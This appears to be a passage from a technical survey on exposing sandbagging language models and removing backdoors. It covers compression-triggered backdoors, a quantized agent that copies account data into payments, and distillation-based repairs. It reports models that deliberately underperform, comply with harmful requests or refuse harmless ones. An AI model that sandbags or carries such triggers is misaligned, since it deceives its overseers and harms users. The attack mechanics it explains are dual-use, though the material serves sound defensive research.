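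The most realistic case involved Mistral Large, which had instructions to do its best on math problems. While looking for the test, it found a note warning that it would not be deployed if it performed too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and two noisy copies solved all 30. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this, even though picking the best of many noisy copies favors lucky ones. If 500 copies each had a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, the best would typically solve about 27, and the chance that any copy solved all 30 would be about 0.3%.

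Later tests were less encouraging, especially for password-locked models. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes adding noise to a locked model's activations instead of its weights, then testing it on 32 math problems. The noise didn't improve accuracy when the model always output its most likely token, and even the best of 100 noise settings helped only a little when it sampled more randomly. Noise worked better on a chatbot prompted to answer like a toddler who can't count.

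*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested noise on harder cases. One team built five models, some of them password-locked, and another team tried to identify which were sandbagging. One sandbagger had learned to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The auditors didn't use noise during the game, but the researchers tried it afterwards.

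The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they weren't, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If both sets of ratios followed bell curves, the AUROC would be only about 66%. Taylor and colleagues concluded that noise doesn't distinguish a sandbagging model from an honest one that has room to improve. They also noted that the many repetitions take a lot of compute on long tasks.

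*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared noise with other ways of recovering hidden ability. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, for models whose prompt gave them a reason to underperform. The last column shows accuracy after light fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers.

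| Model | Underperforming | With noise | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% | 74.5% |

Noise helped Qwen almost as much as fine-tuning did, but slightly hurt GPT-OSS. For Llama, the result varied by about 19 points between repetitions. Two password-locked Mistral models scored only about 16% with noise, but 58% and 51% with five worked examples in the prompt. Two other models scored about 0% with noise. They had been trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activations behind the hidden ability.

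These failures probably depend on what causes the underperformance. If a prompt causes it, the weights are unchanged, so noise only has to make the model follow that prompt less closely. A password lock is part of the weights, and noise strong enough to break it may also damage the ability it hides.

Auditors who have even one correct answer to train on may do better with fine-tuning. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, training on a single worked example recovered the full hidden performance of every sandbagging model on that task. One honest model also gained 10 percentage points on a science test, and the auditors still wrongly suspected it of sandbagging.

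## Checking the compressed copy that will be deployed

Quantization can accidentally restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. An attacker can also use quantization's rounding to create a compression-conditioned backdoor, which stays inactive until a user compresses the model.

Rounding can make a quantized copy misbehave even when the original model behaves well. If quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Suppose a model adds up 1,000 weights and misbehaves if the total is above 280. If every weight is 0.26, the total is 260 and the model behaves well. Quantization raises every weight to 0.3 and the total to 300, so the copy misbehaves. A model with every weight at 0.34 has a total of 340 and misbehaves even before quantization, but its quantized copy is identical to the first model's.

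A quantized model therefore has many possible originals, some harmless and some not. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that originals with the same quantized copy can behave differently. Tests of the original alone can't establish how the copy will behave.

Pruning can have the same effect. If one large weight adds 3 to the score of a harmful answer and 30 small weights subtract 0.1 each, their effects cancel out. Pruning removes the small weights and leaves the large one, so the score rises by 3.

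### Harmless originals and harmful copies

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* showed this in image classifiers in 2021, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) extended it to language models. Dardini and colleagues tested two translation models with a little over a billion parameters each. Once quantized, the models swap words like "enemy" and "ally" when they translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a reference.

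| Model | Version | Friend–foe terms inverted | BLEU on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 16-bit | 0% | 22.87 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100 | 16-bit | 0% | 33.42 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit | 85.02% | 31.30 |

The 4-bit M2M100 lost only about two BLEU points, which a user might accept as a normal effect of quantization. Each result comes from a single training run. The messages came from templates with a small vocabulary, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

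Liu and Yan (2026), in *AgentQ*, studied agents, which are language models that act by writing commands for other programs to carry out. They hid a trigger in the text that a tool returned to a 9-billion-parameter agent. The quantized agent took the attacker's chosen action in 30 of 30 runs, and the 16-bit version in none of 30. Without the trigger, the quantized agent took that action in none of 30 runs. In a banking test, the quantized agent copied account data into an outgoing payment 20 times out of 20 for each item of data.

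*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) did the same with pruning, in five chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An altered Qwen2.5 model complied with 9.3% of harmful requests before pruning and 95.7% after. An altered OLMo 2 model refused 2.1% of harmless requests before and 98.7% after. Another Qwen2.5 model, altered to mention McDonald's, did so in 0.1% of answers before and 99.5% after. These are the highest rates, and with one type of pruning, an altered Llama model mentioned McDonald's in only 4.7% of its answers.

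### What the attacker has to know

None of these attackers controls the compression software or modifies the model after uploading it. They differ in how much they know about what the user will do with the model.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Dardini and colleagues, insider | The exact quantizer the user will choose | The user's data |
| Dardini and colleagues, outsider | The common default quantizers | Which one the user will choose |
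| Liu and Yan | Three public quantization formats, and a tool the agent is likely to have | Which format the user will choose, and what people will ask the agent |
| Egashira and colleagues | The three pruning methods in vLLM, a popular program for running language models | Which method the user will choose, how many weights it will remove, and the sample text used to choose them |

An outside attacker who guesses the wrong quantization format can make the attack largely fail. Dardini and colleagues prepared an NLLB-200 model for 8-bit quantization. The 8-bit copy inverted 83.99% of friend–foe terms, while a copy in NF4, a common 4-bit format, inverted 46.33%, and copies in two other 4-bit formats inverted only 5.12%. For M2M100, the rate fell from 86.44% at 8 bits to 5.46% in NF4.

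Liu and Yan didn't have to guess the format because they prepared each model for all three at once. Their attack also worked 87% of the time with AWQ, a quantizer they hadn't prepared for, but never with GPTQ. AWQ rounds each weight separately, while GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to offset earlier rounding errors, so the attacker can't predict the result one weight at a time.

More complicated rounding doesn't always protect the user, though. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked nine formats in the GGUF family, which people use to run models on their own computers. These formats also choose their rounding to suit each group of weights, but the attack still raised the rate of insecure code by up to 88.7 percentage points. Volunteers often convert other people's models to GGUF and upload the results. An honest volunteer can therefore distribute a harmful copy,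 and the person who downloads it may never have run the original.

An attacker who controls the quantization software doesn't need to tamper with the original model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that inserts the backdoor during rounding. Three existing detectors performed poorly against it.

### The side-by-side test

Dardini and colleagues and Liu and Yan recommend comparing the original's behavior with the copy's. Put together, their advice gives this procedure:

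1. Take the exact file that will go into use, and run it with the same software, instructions and tools.
2. Run the same prompts through the full-precision original.
3. Compare the parts of the answers where a mistake would be dangerous, such as friend–foe terms, payment details, tool calls and refusals, as well as average quality.
4. Repeat the comparison with copies made by several other quantizers.

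Dardini and colleagues report that testing the exact quantized models would have exposed the planted behavior in all their experiments.

The list of tools in step 1 matters because leaving one out can hide the behavior. In Liu and Yan's benchmark, quantized agents never called a telemetry tool unless the prompt contained the trigger. They then set up one agent as a company might, with the telemetry tool always available, and asked it to calculate the return on a $1,000 deposit. The 4-bit agent did the calculation and then called the telemetry tool nine times, although the prompt had no trigger. It did this in all ten runs, while the 16-bit version never did.

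Liu and Yan explain that the benchmark's trigger-free prompts hadn't included the telemetry tool. The missing tool doesn't obviously explain why a quantized agent did nothing wrong in the 30 trigger-free runs described earlier, where the attacker's action was presumably possible. The ten runs also used a setting that removes most randomness, so they are closer to one observation than to ten.

Step 3 focuses on particular fields because quantization changes the wording of most long answers anyway. It is easy to check automatically whether an agent called a tool, or whether a translation contains "ally" instead of "enemy". These checks only help if the prompts are relevant. Even a translator that swaps "ally" and "enemy" without a secret trigger will pass a test made up of restaurant menus.

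The number of prompts needed to detect the behavior depends on how often it appears. A few military messages would expose a model that inverts 85% of friend–foe terms. If a copy misbehaves on 1% of relevant prompts, a user needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once.

Testing copies made with other quantizers can't replace testing the deployed file. Someone who checked only an NF4 copy of the M2M100 model prepared for 8 bits would have seen little wrong. But if the deployed copy behaves well and another copy swaps friend and foe, the user has good reason to distrust the original's source.

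A difference between the versions doesn't prove an attack. In Egashira and colleagues' pruning tests, one method raised an untampered Qwen2.5 model's compliance with harmful requests from 7.7% to 29.0%. The user shouldn't deploy that copy either, but it would be wrong to accuse the uploader.

The comparison also doesn't show which version is biased. Dardini and colleagues altered two small chatbots so that quantization shifted their political summaries to the right, by up to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured the shift relative to the full-precision model, which they had trained on left-wing text, so that model may not have been neutral.

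Inspecting the weights instead of the behavior is unlikely to work. Liu and Yan compared clean and altered models on four statistics and found almost no difference. For example, the share of weights close to a rounding boundary was 1.9% in both.

Comparing the original model with its compressed copy has not yet been properly tested as a detector. Dardini and colleagues propose automated comparison of the two versions, targeted tests of security-critical fields, and monitoring for unusual changes in activations, but they leave building and validating such detectors to future work. Liu and Yan recommend flagging any difference in behavior, but they do not measure how many harmless models this would flag.

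### Copies that also need a trigger

The side-by-side test works on behaviors that need no trigger beyond compression, such as refusing harmless requests. It can miss a backdoor that needs both compression and a trigger. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, define this case with four conditions:

$$f_W(x)=y,\quad f_W(x_t)=y,\quad f_{Q(W)}(x)=y,\quad f_{Q(W)}(x_t)=y_t$$

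Here $f_W$ is the original model, $f_{Q(W)}$ is its quantized copy, $x$ is an ordinary input with correct answer $y$, $x_t$ is the same input with the trigger, and $y_t$ is the attacker's answer. A test on ordinary inputs compares $f_W(x)$ with $f_{Q(W)}(x)$, and both equal $y$.

In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) built nine image classifiers of this type, with a white square as the trigger. The square activated the backdoor on at most 1.04% of images before quantization and at least 98.79% after it. The two versions' accuracy on clean images differed by at most half a percentage point, so comparing their accuracy on ordinary photos would not have revealed the backdoor.

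If the user ran both versions on every input during deployment, the trigger would cause them to disagree. But most users compress a model to avoid running the full-precision one. A service could perhaps run the full-precision model only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

The user can also search for a trigger, and should search the quantized copy as well as the original. Pandey and Ye point out that most evaluations of backdoor defenses use only full-precision models. These backdoors leave nothing to find in a full-precision model. Neural Cleanse, which Pandey and Ye also tested, flagged four of Ma and colleagues' nine quantized classifiers. STRIP, which checks whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the image is heavily altered, separated triggered from clean images in a quantized classifier but not in the full-precision original.

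Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, offer a guarantee for individual inputs. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the correct answer's logit over the runner-up, $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_2$ the total size of the change in the weights, and $L$ a limit on how fast the logits can change as the weights do. Compression can change the answer only if

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_2$$

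In a test on one image and a classifier with a pruning-activated backdoor, the lead was 2.55. Pruning 10% of the weights made the right-hand side 1.61, which is less than the lead, so the answer couldn't change. Above 10% the guarantee no longer held, although the answer didn't change until 17%. The test used an estimate of $L$, which weakens the guarantee in practice. The guarantee also covers only the input being checked, so a user without the trigger can't use it to rule out a backdoor.

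Low-rank compression also needs checking, along with pruning and quantization. It replaces a table of weights with a simpler one that takes fewer numbers to store. Evans and Tanner found that compressing only the last layer of one image classifier this way raised the attack's success rate from 10.1% to 96.2%.

### Repairing the copy from the original

A harmless original is useful for more than detection. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, use it as a reference for repairing the quantized copy, without knowing what the planted behavior is:

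1. Run the quantized model on 50 ordinary prompts, and record what goes into each linear layer, a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights.
2. Give the same input to the full-precision version of that layer, and subtract the quantized layer's output from its output.
3. Find the directions in which these differences are largest.
4. Add a correction to the quantized layer that restores the full-precision output in those directions.

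Using the same input for both versions separates the layer's own rounding error from errors that earlier layers passed on. If $f_F$ and $f_Q$ are the full-precision and quantized layers, $z$ is the input, and $P$ keeps only the chosen directions, the repaired layer computes

$$f_Q(z) + P\left[f_F(z) - f_Q(z)\right]$$

For example, suppose the full-precision layer outputs (3, 1) and the quantized layer outputs (1, 0.9). The difference is (2, 0.1). If the method restores only the first coordinate, the repaired output is (3, 0.9).

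The user computes the correction once and no longer needs the full-precision model afterwards. Restoring 32 directions per layer increased average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 gibibytes, while restoring every observed direction increased it to 4.90 gibibytes.

Seo and colleagues tested ReQOR on four chatbots with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The table shows four results for one of the attacks, averaged over three quantization formats. The last row shows the worst result for the full repair.

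| Model and planted behavior | Original | Quantized | Repaired, 32 directions | Repaired, all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mentions McDonald's | 0% | 76.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, refuses harmless requests | 0.45% | 100% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, answers harmful requests | 5.11% | 91.11% | 3.33% | 1.11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, refuses harmless requests | 0.89% | 39.56% | 11.78% | 11.34% |

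The full repair also raised MMLU accuracy by 0.89 to 3.20 percentage points, presumably because it undoes some of the ordinary damage from rounding. In three cases that Seo and colleagues examined closely, restoring the single largest direction in each layer cut attack success to zero, while restoring 32 random directions left it mostly intact.

Yang and colleagues' rival method, QVec, changes the original's weights before quantization. It measures how far rounding moves each weight, then moves the weight part of that distance the other way:

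$$W' = W - \alpha\left(Q(W) - W\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a weight of 0.26 that would round up to 0.3 becomes 0.248 and rounds down to 0.2 instead. In Seo and colleagues' tests, QVec suppressed the planted behaviors about as well as ReQOR but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.87 to 11.44 points. Seo and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.3$ throughout, whereas Yang and colleagues choose $\alpha$ partly by checking accuracy, so QVec might do better with $\alpha$ chosen that way.

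Adding random noise to the weights before quantizing, which Ma and colleagues had recommended, is simpler and often worked nearly as well. But the user has to choose the right amount of noise. A tenth of that amount left attack success as high as 47.56% in one case, and ten times that amount severely damaged the model.

ReQOR's advantage was clearest against a different attack, in which a few extremely large weights distort the rounding of the others. Quantized models showed the planted behavior 68.17% of the time. The rate was still 58.67% with noise and 65.58% with QVec, but ReQOR reduced it to 6.92% with 32 directions and 0.33% with all of them.

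ReQOR depends on a harmless original. If the original has an ordinary backdoor, the repair may restore the backdoor too. Seo and colleagues tested only behaviors that need no trigger, so we don't know how well a repair based on ordinary prompts would work against backdoors like Liu and Yan's. Seo and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about the method and keep the differences small on ordinary prompts.

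For pruned models, Egashira and colleagues found only partial defenses. The pruning method SparseGPT uses sample text to decide which weights to remove and how to adjust the rest. When that text consisted of refusals of harmful requests, compliance with such requests fell from 36–89% to below 4%, but average benchmark scores also fell by 3 to 4 points. The same text barely helped with the pruning method Wanda. Fine-tuning a pruned model on a mixture of refusals and general instructions nearly eliminated its compliance after five updates, but general instructions alone did not, so a user would have to know which behavior to train against.

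## Replacing a suspect model with a distilled student

ReQOR can repair a quantized copy because the user also has a harmless original. A user who has only the suspect model can instead distill it on clean data and use the student in its place. Whether the student loses the backdoor depends on where its weights come from and, even more, on the distillation data.

### Neural attention distillation

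*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reverses the usual roles by using the suspect classifier as the student and a copy of it with some extra training as the teacher. The user needs the suspect's weights and a small set of clean, labeled images, equal to 5% of the training data in the main experiments.

1. Copy the suspect and fine-tune the copy on the clean images, which weakens the backdoor. This copy is the teacher, and its weights don't change again.
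2. Run the teacher and the original suspect, now the student, on the same clean images.
3. At three depths in each network, compute an attention map, which records how strongly the network responds to each part of the image.
4. Train the student to bring its maps closer to the teacher's while still classifying the images correctly. Stop after a few passes through the data.

A layer of an image network produces a grid of activations for each of its $C$ channels. If $F_i$ is the grid for channel $i$, the attention map adds up the squares at each location:

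$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

The loss at depth $l$ is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's, after dividing each by its own length:

$$L_l = \left\lVert \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\lVert A(F_T^l)\rVert_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\lVert A(F_S^l)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

The total loss adds the usual cross-entropy with the correct labels, $L_{\text{CE}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{3} L_l$$

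In a made-up example, a layer has two channels and an image has two regions, a cat's face and a corner. The student's activations are 1 and 2 at the face and 3 and 1 in the corner, so its map is (5, 10), or (0.45, 0.89) after rescaling. The teacher's activations are 3 and 1 at the face and 1 and 2 in the corner, so its map is (10, 5), or (0.89, 0.45). The loss is 0.63, and lowering it moves the student's attention from the corner to the face.

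It isn't obvious why matching maps on clean images should disable a trigger, since those images don't contain one. Li and colleagues argue that the map combines all the channels, so training also adjusts channels that serve the backdoor, even if clean images don't activate them. This could work for channels that clean images activate slightly, but it can't be quite right for a channel at exactly zero, because the slope of a square is zero there.

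Fine-tuning alone lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0% to 37.4%, and neural attention distillation lowered it to 7.2%. The student therefore probably ended up with a weaker backdoor than its teacher. If the student trains for too many passes, it can start to copy what remains of the teacher's backdoor, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out images levels off. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set instead of 5%, attack success was still 35.9%.

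These results may be optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each attack, which a user who doesn't know the attack can't do. Li and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level.

### Two later tests

Neural attention distillation is now mostly a baseline for newer methods, and re-tests differ on how well it works. Xie and colleagues compared it with their own detector, BaDExpert, on 12 attacks. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested it on five attacks in *From Toxic to Trustworthy*. The last column is the fidelity score from TrojAI, computed here from the averages.

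| Test | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 6 attacks | 99.0% | 7.2% | 83.5% | 80.8% | 0.90 |
| Re-test, 12 attacks | 97.2% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.1% | 0.86 |
| Re-test, 5 attacks | 97.0% | 49.5% | 90.8% | 90.3% | 0.49 |

Xie and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if its success rate fell below 20%. By that standard the method stopped 11 of the 12 attacks. The exception was Dynamic, whose trigger changes from image to image, and which still succeeded 22.4% of the time. The 7.2-point loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. When they applied the method to a classifier with no backdoor, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.6%, so a user who applies it as a precaution may make a clean model worse.

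In Zhang and colleagues' re-test, accuracy barely fell, but much more of the backdoor survived than in the other re-test. An attack that blends a second picture into the image still worked 48.1% of the time, compared with 11.8% in the other re-test. The warping attack worked 23.0% of the time, compared with 1.8%. Gentler training would explain both the higher accuracy and the surviving backdoors, though the two teams also used slightly different networks. ATTEQ-NN, a newer attack that chooses the trigger's position to suit the data, still succeeded 99.3% of the time.

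Later methods kept the attention maps but changed what the student has to match. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also matches how the maps at different depths relate to one another. Zhang and colleagues need no second network because they attach temporary classifiers to the shallower parts of the suspect model and use its deepest part as their teacher. This lowered average attack success to 4.5%, and to 8.4% for the ATTEQ-NN attack, while accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

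A further stage trained the student on poisoned images with their labels removed, which lowered attack success to 1.9% and raised accuracy to 95.2%, higher than the suspect model's. The extra images probably account for much of the accuracy gain. This stage requires images from the suspect model's training set, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely gets.

### Fresh weights or the suspect's own

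All of these repairs start from weights that contain the backdoor. A student with random initial weights avoids this, but it has to learn everything from the beginning.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show what random initialization removes in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on English only. They then distilled the English-only model into two students, one initialized with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. Both students matched the teacher's predictions almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English.

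Next they trained both students on Korean. The one that had started as the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the fresh one learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher did. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs while one keeps a hidden ability in its weights. A repaired suspect might likewise keep a backdoor that a little further training could restore. This is only an analogy, because Lee and colleagues tested knowledge, not backdoors.

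In practice nobody has an English-only teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore made a model unlearn Korean by ordinary methods, which suppress an ability without removing it, and distilled the result into a fresh student. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model did. How well a student resists relearning depends partly on how well its teacher suppresses the ability. In a similar test on arithmetic, one unlearning method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the multiplication and division it was supposed to forget, compared with 1.3% for another method. The student of the first teacher resisted relearning less well.

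Training a fresh language model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights partway. If $\theta$ is a weight of the unlearned model and $N$ is a random number, the student starts with

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a random number of 0.2 produce a new weight of 0.212. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material it should keep. More damage makes the removal more durable but lengthens the recovery. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and training it took 60–80% as much compute.

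On Gemma 2, a public model with 2 billion parameters, the method lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Some competing methods achieved a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training.

For backdoors themselves, the best comparison is a baseline in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They distilled ten backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers into fresh, narrower students, using 10,000 clean images. Average attack success fell from 98.7% in the teachers to 5.5% in the students, and the highest rate for any trigger was 17.8%. Some of the 5.5% is probably ordinary error, because a student that misclassifies a quarter of images will sometimes pick the attacker's class by accident.

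Average accuracy fell from 92.8% to 75.5%, and fidelity was 0.77. Neural attention distillation did better in the 12-attack re-test with far fewer clean images. The networks and attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a fresh student is a poor choice for someone with little clean data. It makes more sense for a developer who has plenty of data and was going to distill the model anyway.

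Making the student smaller doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. When Ma planted a backdoor through the distillation data, shrinking the student from 11.2 million parameters to 3.0 million left attack success at 99–100%. A backdoor needs little capacity, which fits the earlier evidence that backdoors are easier to learn than ordinary recognition.

A student can be trained to match the teacher's outputs or its internal features. Features carry more information, which helps when clean data is scarce, but they can also transfer more of the backdoor. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that in language models, refusal backdoors transfer weakly when the student trains on text the teacher has written and substantially more when it trains on the teacher's logits. Li and colleagues chose attention maps over raw features because a trigger's effect may be scattered across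 many channels, and the map gathers it in one place.

### Finding the trigger, then training the model to ignore it

A user who knows the trigger can repair the suspect model more directly. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this, called UNMASK. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fills in several at a time, in any order. It can also fill in a blank anywhere in the prompt, and UNMASK uses this ability to examine the prompt one token at a time.

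1. Hide one token of the prompt and measure how much the model's first predictions for the answer change. This is the token's influence, the average of the five largest KL divergences among the answer's positions.
2. Find the probability $c$ that the model gives to the hidden token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and the probability $m$ when the whole prompt is hidden. The token's independence is $m/(m+c)$.
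3. Multiply the two numbers. If the highest product in the prompt exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts, flag the prompt and treat that token as the trigger.

Suppose someone puts "sudo" in front of a request for a soup recipe. The model gives "sudo" a probability of $c = 0.0001$ in this prompt and $m = 0.0009$ without context, so its independence is 0.9. If its influence is 4, it scores 3.6. The word "soup" might also have a large influence, say 2, but the rest of the prompt makes it more likely. With $c = 0.09$ and $m = 0.01$, its independence is 0.1 and it scores 0.2.

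For the repair, the teacher is a frozen copy of the suspect, and the student starts as another copy. The teacher sees only a clean prompt $x$, while the student sees both $x$ and $x_t$, the same prompt with the trigger inserted. If $p_T^j$ and $p_S^j$ are their predictions for position $j$ of the answer, the loss is

$$L = \sum_j \text{KL}\left(p_T^j(x)\,\Vert\,p_S^j(x_t)\right) + \sum_j \text{KL}\left(p_T^j(x)\,\Vert\,p_S^j(x)\right)$$

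The first sum trains the student to answer as if the trigger weren't there, and the second keeps its ordinary answers the same. The student starts as an exact copy, so the second sum starts at zero. Distilling on clean prompts alone would therefore change nothing, which is why the method has to find the trigger first.

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models. It caught 99.3% of triggered prompts while flagging 5% of clean ones. The best of seven detectors adapted from other kinds of model caught 54.8%. Training on 512 unlabeled clean prompts cut average attack success from 95% to 1%. For the backdoors that were hardest to remove, which bypassed the models' safety training, attack success fell from 89% to 5% in one model and from 87% to 4% in another. A separate language model rated the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 5, and the average fell only from 3.57 to 3.56.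 The largest drop in any setting was from 3.76 to 3.38.

An attacker can try to hide the trigger's influence by penalizing that influence while planting the backdoor. In the one configuration that Wang and colleagues tested, a strong penalty reduced the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 6%. Triggers of several tokens were somewhat harder to detect, but the AUROC was still at least 94.9% in all 16 settings.

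However, UNMASK finds the trigger inside a suspicious prompt, so somebody has to use the trigger first. It also flagged 5.2–7.6% of prompts to models with no backdoor. A user who repaired the model after such a false alarm would train it to ignore a harmless word, which could do harm if the word were "not". The repair also targets one trigger, so a second one could survive.

The detection step depends on the model's ability to fill in blanks, but the repair needs only a known trigger. In principle, the repair could also use a trigger found in an ordinary chatbot by a tool such as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner.

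### Synthetic data can carry the backdoor across

Sometimes a user has no clean data, for example because the suspect model was trained on private medical records. Data-free distillation uses synthetic or unrelated images instead. Hong and colleagues tested three versions of it on the same ten backdoors. Depending on the version, three to eight of the triggers still worked on the student more than 90% of the time.

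The table shows one of these triggers, a watermark, with the same design of teacher and student throughout. The teacher's accuracy was 93.8%.

| Distillation data | Student's accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean images | 77.5% | 11.1% |
| Images from a generator that seeks disagreement | 82.7% | 93.9% |
| Synthetic images with further goals for quality | 89.1% | 99.0% |
| Crops from a single large picture | 82.3% | 100% |

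All three backdoored students were more accurate than the student distilled on clean images. Anyone choosing among these students by clean accuracy would have picked the one distilled on higher-quality synthetic images, which had a working backdoor.

The generator transfers the backdoor because it is trained to find inputs on which the teacher and student disagree, which can lead it to produce inputs that resemble the trigger even if no one knows what the trigger is. DHBE's generator would transfer the backdoor for the same reason without its extra restraint.

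The result with the crops is more surprising because the teacher didn't help choose them and nobody added a trigger. Hong and colleagues attribute it to the teacher's answers, which can contain traces of the backdoor even on unrelated images. They also suggest that the watermark looks enough like random noise that some crops resemble it. Clean distillation data should therefore lack a deliberate trigger and also look like the suspect model's normal inputs.

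Their defense randomly shuffles the channels in the teacher's last few layers. This usually breaks ordinary recognition, which depends on many channels, but a backdoor often survives because it depends on only a few. If the shuffled teacher still gives the same answer for an image, the method treats the image as suspicious and discourages the generator from making more like it. A second step searches for one small change that alters the student's answers on most images, then trains the student to ignore it.

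With the disagreement-seeking generator, the defense lowered the watermark's success rate from 93.9% to 22.5% and the student's accuracy from 82.7% to 78.2%. With the crops, attack success fell from 100% to 21.8%, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 62.3%. Clean images were safer than the defended synthetic ones in both cases.

### A clean teacher doesn't protect against poisoned data

In Ma's experiments on CIFAR-10, the attacker takes pictures of deer and changes them almost invisibly until the clean teacher labels them "frog". The attacker then adds a white square three pixels wide to each and keeps only the pictures that the teacher still labels "frog".

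When the pictures were changed in the most effective ways, the student misclassified 99–100% of ordinary deer pictures once the square was added. Its accuracy on clean pictures was about as high as that of a student distilled on clean data, or higher. These experiments poisoned the deer class heavily, but replacing 10% of the deer pictures, or 500 of the 50,000 images, was enough for a success rate of about 75%. One well-known technique for making very subtle changes had a success rate of only 6–13%, perhaps because the student learned to rely on the changes rather than on the square.

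An ordinary poisoned image, with a trigger and a false label, is much less dangerous here. Ma trained students on a mixture of the labels and the teacher's probabilities:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

Ordinary poisoning worked nearly every time when $\lambda$ was 0 and the student learned only from labels. It almost never worked when $\lambda$ was 1 and the student learned only from the teacher, because the clean teacher still classifies images with the square as "deer". Ma's manipulated images had a success rate of roughly 80% or more at every value of $\lambda$, because the teacher itself gives the wrong answer. Discarding the labels therefore stops ordinary poisoning but not this attack.

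*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) points out that in language models, too, triggered prompts in the distillation text may teach the student the backdoor. Backdoors can also transfer through clean data. De Muri and colleagues built some that reached about 60% attack success in students.

### Before the student goes into use

The user should measure the student's **clean accuracy** on ordinary inputs not used in distillation, and compare it with the suspect's accuracy on the same inputs. The comparison shows how much accuracy is lost by replacing the suspect, but not whether the student inherited the backdoor, as the students distilled on synthetic images demonstrate.

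**Attack success on known triggers.** The success rate needs a baseline because a student without the backdoor can also assign triggered inputs to the attacker's class. In one of Ma's tests, a student distilled only on clean data labeled 39% of chihuahuas with a white square as Egyptian cats, presumably because it easily confused the two animals. The backdoored student did so for 98%. The user should therefore run the same triggered inputs through a student that never encountered the trigger, and leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's class.

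A defender who knows no triggers can still test the repair by planting a backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and checking whether distillation removes it. Success is encouraging only for triggers similar to the planted one.

The user should know who supplied every distillation input and whether the suspect model was used to generate or select any of them. Ma suggests discarding images whose predicted label changes under small alterations, and looking for groups of similar images that the teacher assigns to an unrelated class, but didn't test either idea. Checking labels against a trusted teacher wouldn't help, because the attacker kept only images on which the suspect and trusted teachers agree.

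## Testing whether the student inherited the flaw

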